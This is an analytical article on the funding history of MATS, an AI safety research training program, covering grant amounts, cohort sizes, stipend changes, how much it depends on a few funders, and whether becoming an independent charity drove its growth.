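The first four cohorts add up to 154 scholars, one fewer than the total MATS gave in October 2023. Some later entries are rougher. The organizers gave two different numbers of mentors for the winter of 2023–24, and the entry for the winter of 2025–26 is based on Kidd's statement that MATS supported 100 people twice a year. The research funding figure for the seventh cohort may also be too low. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* records the $660,000, but Open Philanthropy later listed two grants totaling $2,321,550 for the same purpose and didn't say whether they included the $660,000.

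The program grew quickly under the Stanford name, from 31 scholars in the summer of 2022, which MATS calls its first full-scale program, to 58 the following winter. Open Philanthropy funded BERI for that winter cohort, the program's third, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records the grants to AI Safety Support in the same month. The two charities received a total of $3,585,268.

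In June 2023 the two charities received $1,669,782 from Open Philanthropy for the fourth cohort, 53 percent less than for the previous cohort, although the fourth was slightly larger. Funding per scholar fell from about $62,000 to $28,000. In November 2023 the charities received $3,373,999, twice as much as in June and only 6 percent less than a year earlier.

Most of the June cut fell on BERI, whose grant shrank by 79 percent, while Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support only 19 percent less than before. AI Safety Support paid the stipends, so the cut probably affected mainly other costs, such as offices, housing and staff. The balance between the two organizations' grants shifted back in November. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* describes a grant of $732,631, close to the $756,000 that 63 stipends of $12,000 would have cost.

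These comparisons leave out money from other donors and grants to Conjecture, which ran the London extensions. Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $457,380 in October 2022 and $245,000 in April 2023. Adding the second grant to the third cohort's total makes the decrease 56 percent.

A larger problem is that a grant for one cohort may have paid for another. If the $1.95 million that BERI later passed to MATS Research was left over from earlier grants, BERI had not spent all of that grant money on the cohorts it was meant for. The November 2023 total may also cover more than one winter. Good Ventures does not say which cohort BERI's share was for, and the organizers said around that time that Open Philanthropy had given them a year's running costs. The summer drop and the winter recovery may therefore both have been smaller than the grants suggest.

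Open Philanthropy made the small June grants while it still described the program as SERI's, and the larger November grants after it had stopped doing so. This order does not suggest that the program lost money by leaving SERI.

### The shortage of 2023

The organizers said that money limited the size of the summer 2023 cohort. After each mentor told them how many scholars they could take, the organizers allocated places based on how much they expected each mentor's next scholar to add. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could add more than an experienced mentor's eighth. The organizers later thanked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "Speculation Grantors", and wrote that they could not have run the summer program without their donations.

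MATS was still short of money in October, when it described itself as "currently funding constrained" in its call for applicants and asked for donations. It also appealed to the public on Manifund, where it estimated that one scholar cost about $35,000, not counting the time of its eight full-time staff. Donors there paid for 8.5 more scholars that winter. Each actually cost $22,400, so the donors must have given roughly $190,000.

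Because of the shortage, MATS also had to limit the tests it used in selection. It hired a company to test applicants' programming skills, but could afford tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application themselves to decide who should be tested. MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants in both the summer and the winter.

The most visible saving was in stipends, which MATS and AI Safety Support cut from $40 an hour in the summer to $30 in the winter. The organizers had asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, or about $22 without the 35 percent who would have come for nothing. The organizers admitted that the survey missed people who had stayed away because of low pay, and they knew of one person who had not applied because of the lower stipend. A reader of the October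 call calculated that weekly pay was 41 percent lower than in the previous year's program, partly because the new program was longer.

The organizers said the stipend cut made room for about 18 more scholars, which seems high. Paying 63 people about $4,000 less each saves roughly $250,000, enough to fund 11 places at $22,400 per scholar. The estimate of 18 is more plausible if stipends are the only cost, but each scholar also needed housing and a desk.

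### Growth from 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, the organizers again expected less money than they wanted. They had 1,220 applicants for the summer and planned to accept 3 to 5 percent, or 37 to 61 people. Open Philanthropy then made its May and June grants, worth $5.76 million for two cohorts, and the organizers announced on Manifund that they needed no more money for the summer. MATS's *Anish Mudide*, a profile of one participant, puts the summer cohort at about 90 scholars, or 7 percent of the applicants. The cohort also had 40 mentors, about twice as many as the winter before.

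The next cohorts grew more slowly. In its March 2025 call for applications, MATS (2025) said its last two programs had supported 80 to 90 scholars. The summer 2025 program had 98. Late that year, Kidd described the program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", but he was raising money for more places at $40,800 each. He wanted cohorts of 120 and a third program every year.

MATS announced the summer 2026 program as its largest yet and scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London. It described the autumn program as part of a move to three programs a year. London, once only a site for the extension phase, now hosts part of the main program, and MATS employs research managers there. MATS had eight staff in late 2023 and employed 27 people over the course of 2024, though the second figure includes anyone who worked for only part of the year.

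Donations grew even faster. MATS lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. The actual increase was smaller, because the 2024 figure excludes another $3.1 million that AI Safety Support received for the program. One payment of $11,823,980 in July 2025 was probably the first installment of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant, since it is within $20 of half the total. The only donation listed for 2026 so far is access to OpenAI's products, worth an estimated $120,000.

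MATS has also reversed the stipend cut. The autumn 2026 stipend was $5,000 a month, close to the reduced rate of 2023. For the summer of 2027, MATS offers $19,200 for twelve weeks, or $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. This is the same hourly rate as in the summer of 2023, although inflation has reduced its value. Scholars will also get $24,000 worth of computing.

### Dependence on funders and the choice of mentors

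MATS gained few new sources of money after becoming independent. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided 65 percent of its cash donations in 2024, when most of the rest came from BERI, and 96 percent in 2025. Donors other than these three gave about $706,000 in 2024 and $430,000 in 2025. Founders Pledge, which gave $584,000 in December 2024, was not on the 2025 donor list.

Kidd had acknowledged in late 2023 that this dependence affected the research. The reader who wanted more room for speculative research after the summer cohort worried that MATS favored evaluations and mechanistic interpretability because they give researchers quick feedback and easily judged results. Asked about a better balance, the reader suggested cutting both fields' shares by half or more, especially for evaluations.

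Kidd disagreed. He thought projects that often "touch reality" usually do the most to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He said MATS supported speculative work as a hedge and because it might lead to a new approach. As examples, he pointed to projects that summer on the theory of agents and on cooperation between AI systems. But he wrote that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more varied funding so it could take more speculative bets, and he asked readers to suggest large donors.

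MATS had turned down only about two people who wanted to be mentors that summer, so funders' preferences cannot have kept many out directly. Those preferences could still have influenced how many scholars each mentor got, or who thought it worthwhile to apply. They could also affect the size of a cohort. In their account of the following winter, the organizers said that this depended on funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. If MATS had chosen mentors whom Open Philanthropy thought unpromising, it might have had fewer places for everyone.

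The reader's concern about balance had some basis. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 percent of scholars' presentations involved interpretability, and the organizers decided this was too much. They planned to add mentors in AI governance and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. They also recognized that a program of about 60 scholars could influence the direction of a field with only about 500 technical researchers. There is no evidence, though, that a funder had asked for more interpretability.

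MATS has since expanded into more subjects while relying more on one funder, Coefficient Giving. By 2026 it had tracks in policy, security, biosecurity and founding new organizations. This reliance evidently did not confine MATS to a few technical fields, but it could still make MATS reluctant to support research that Coefficient Giving considers unpromising, whatever the subject.

### Whether independence caused the growth

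Dropping the Stanford name doesn't seem to have made MATS grow. The winter 2023–24 cohort, when the effect should have appeared, had only three more scholars than the one before. The growth in summer 2024 fits better with the program's new legal status, since MATS says it became a charity during that cohort. But the program had also grown quickly before becoming a charity, from 5 scholars to 58 in about a year under SERI and BERI.

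The 2024 grants are also evidence that legal independence was not the main cause of the program's growth. AI Safety Support received 41 percent of Open Philanthropy's money for the sixth and seventh cohorts, as well as the October grant that Good Ventures recorded for the extension. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to expand the program through a sponsor.

Independence made some gifts easier. On Manifund, a donor named Craig Falls asked whether MATS was a 501(c)(3) charity, because he wanted to give from a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay only recognized charities. Austin Chen, who answered for Manifund, was not sure. Manifund could pass the money on, but normally only for gifts of at least $5,000. Falls eventually found that he could send it to BERI with a note mentioning MATS. Donors avoid this trouble when a program is its own charity, and by late 2024 MATS stated its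 tax status directly above its request for donations. However, such gifts were too small to explain cohorts of 90 or 120. Kidd wrote in late 2024 that donations through Manifund had paid for about 11 extra scholars.

The supply of mentors grew much more. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and together asked for 223 scholars, more than twice as many as the cohort could take. For summer 2025, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and accepted about half that number. MATS needed these mentors to grow as much as it did. But in 2023 mentors already wanted more scholars than MATS could afford, so a lack of mentors does not explain why the program stayed small that year. There was no shortage of scholar applicants either, since MATS had turned away most of them even before their number nearly tripled.

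Demand for people with this training may have made the program more attractive to fund. In their appeal on Manifund, the organizers took seriously the concern that alumni might not find enough jobs or grants. Kidd later reported that 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 worked on AI safety, and MATS now reports 75 percent for those who took part before 2026. These figures do not measure employers' demand for staff, because they include alumni who founded organizations and probably some who live on research grants.

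Funders' larger budgets are the best-supported explanation for MATS's growth. MATS had enough mentors and applicants for a bigger program, knew what each extra place cost, and grew when Open Philanthropy gave it more money. Coefficient Giving has made much larger grants elsewhere. In its 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund mentions a $160 million grant to the organization formed when Timaeus, a research group founded by MATS alumni, merged with another called Resolution. This was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. However, it is only one example, and the grant probably came after MATS had started to expand.

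Open Philanthropy has not explained why it committed so much to MATS in May 2025. It may have been more willing to promise two years of funding to a charity with its own board and audited accounts than to a project inside BERI. If so, independence contributed to the later growth, but only because a funder was already prepared to spend the money.
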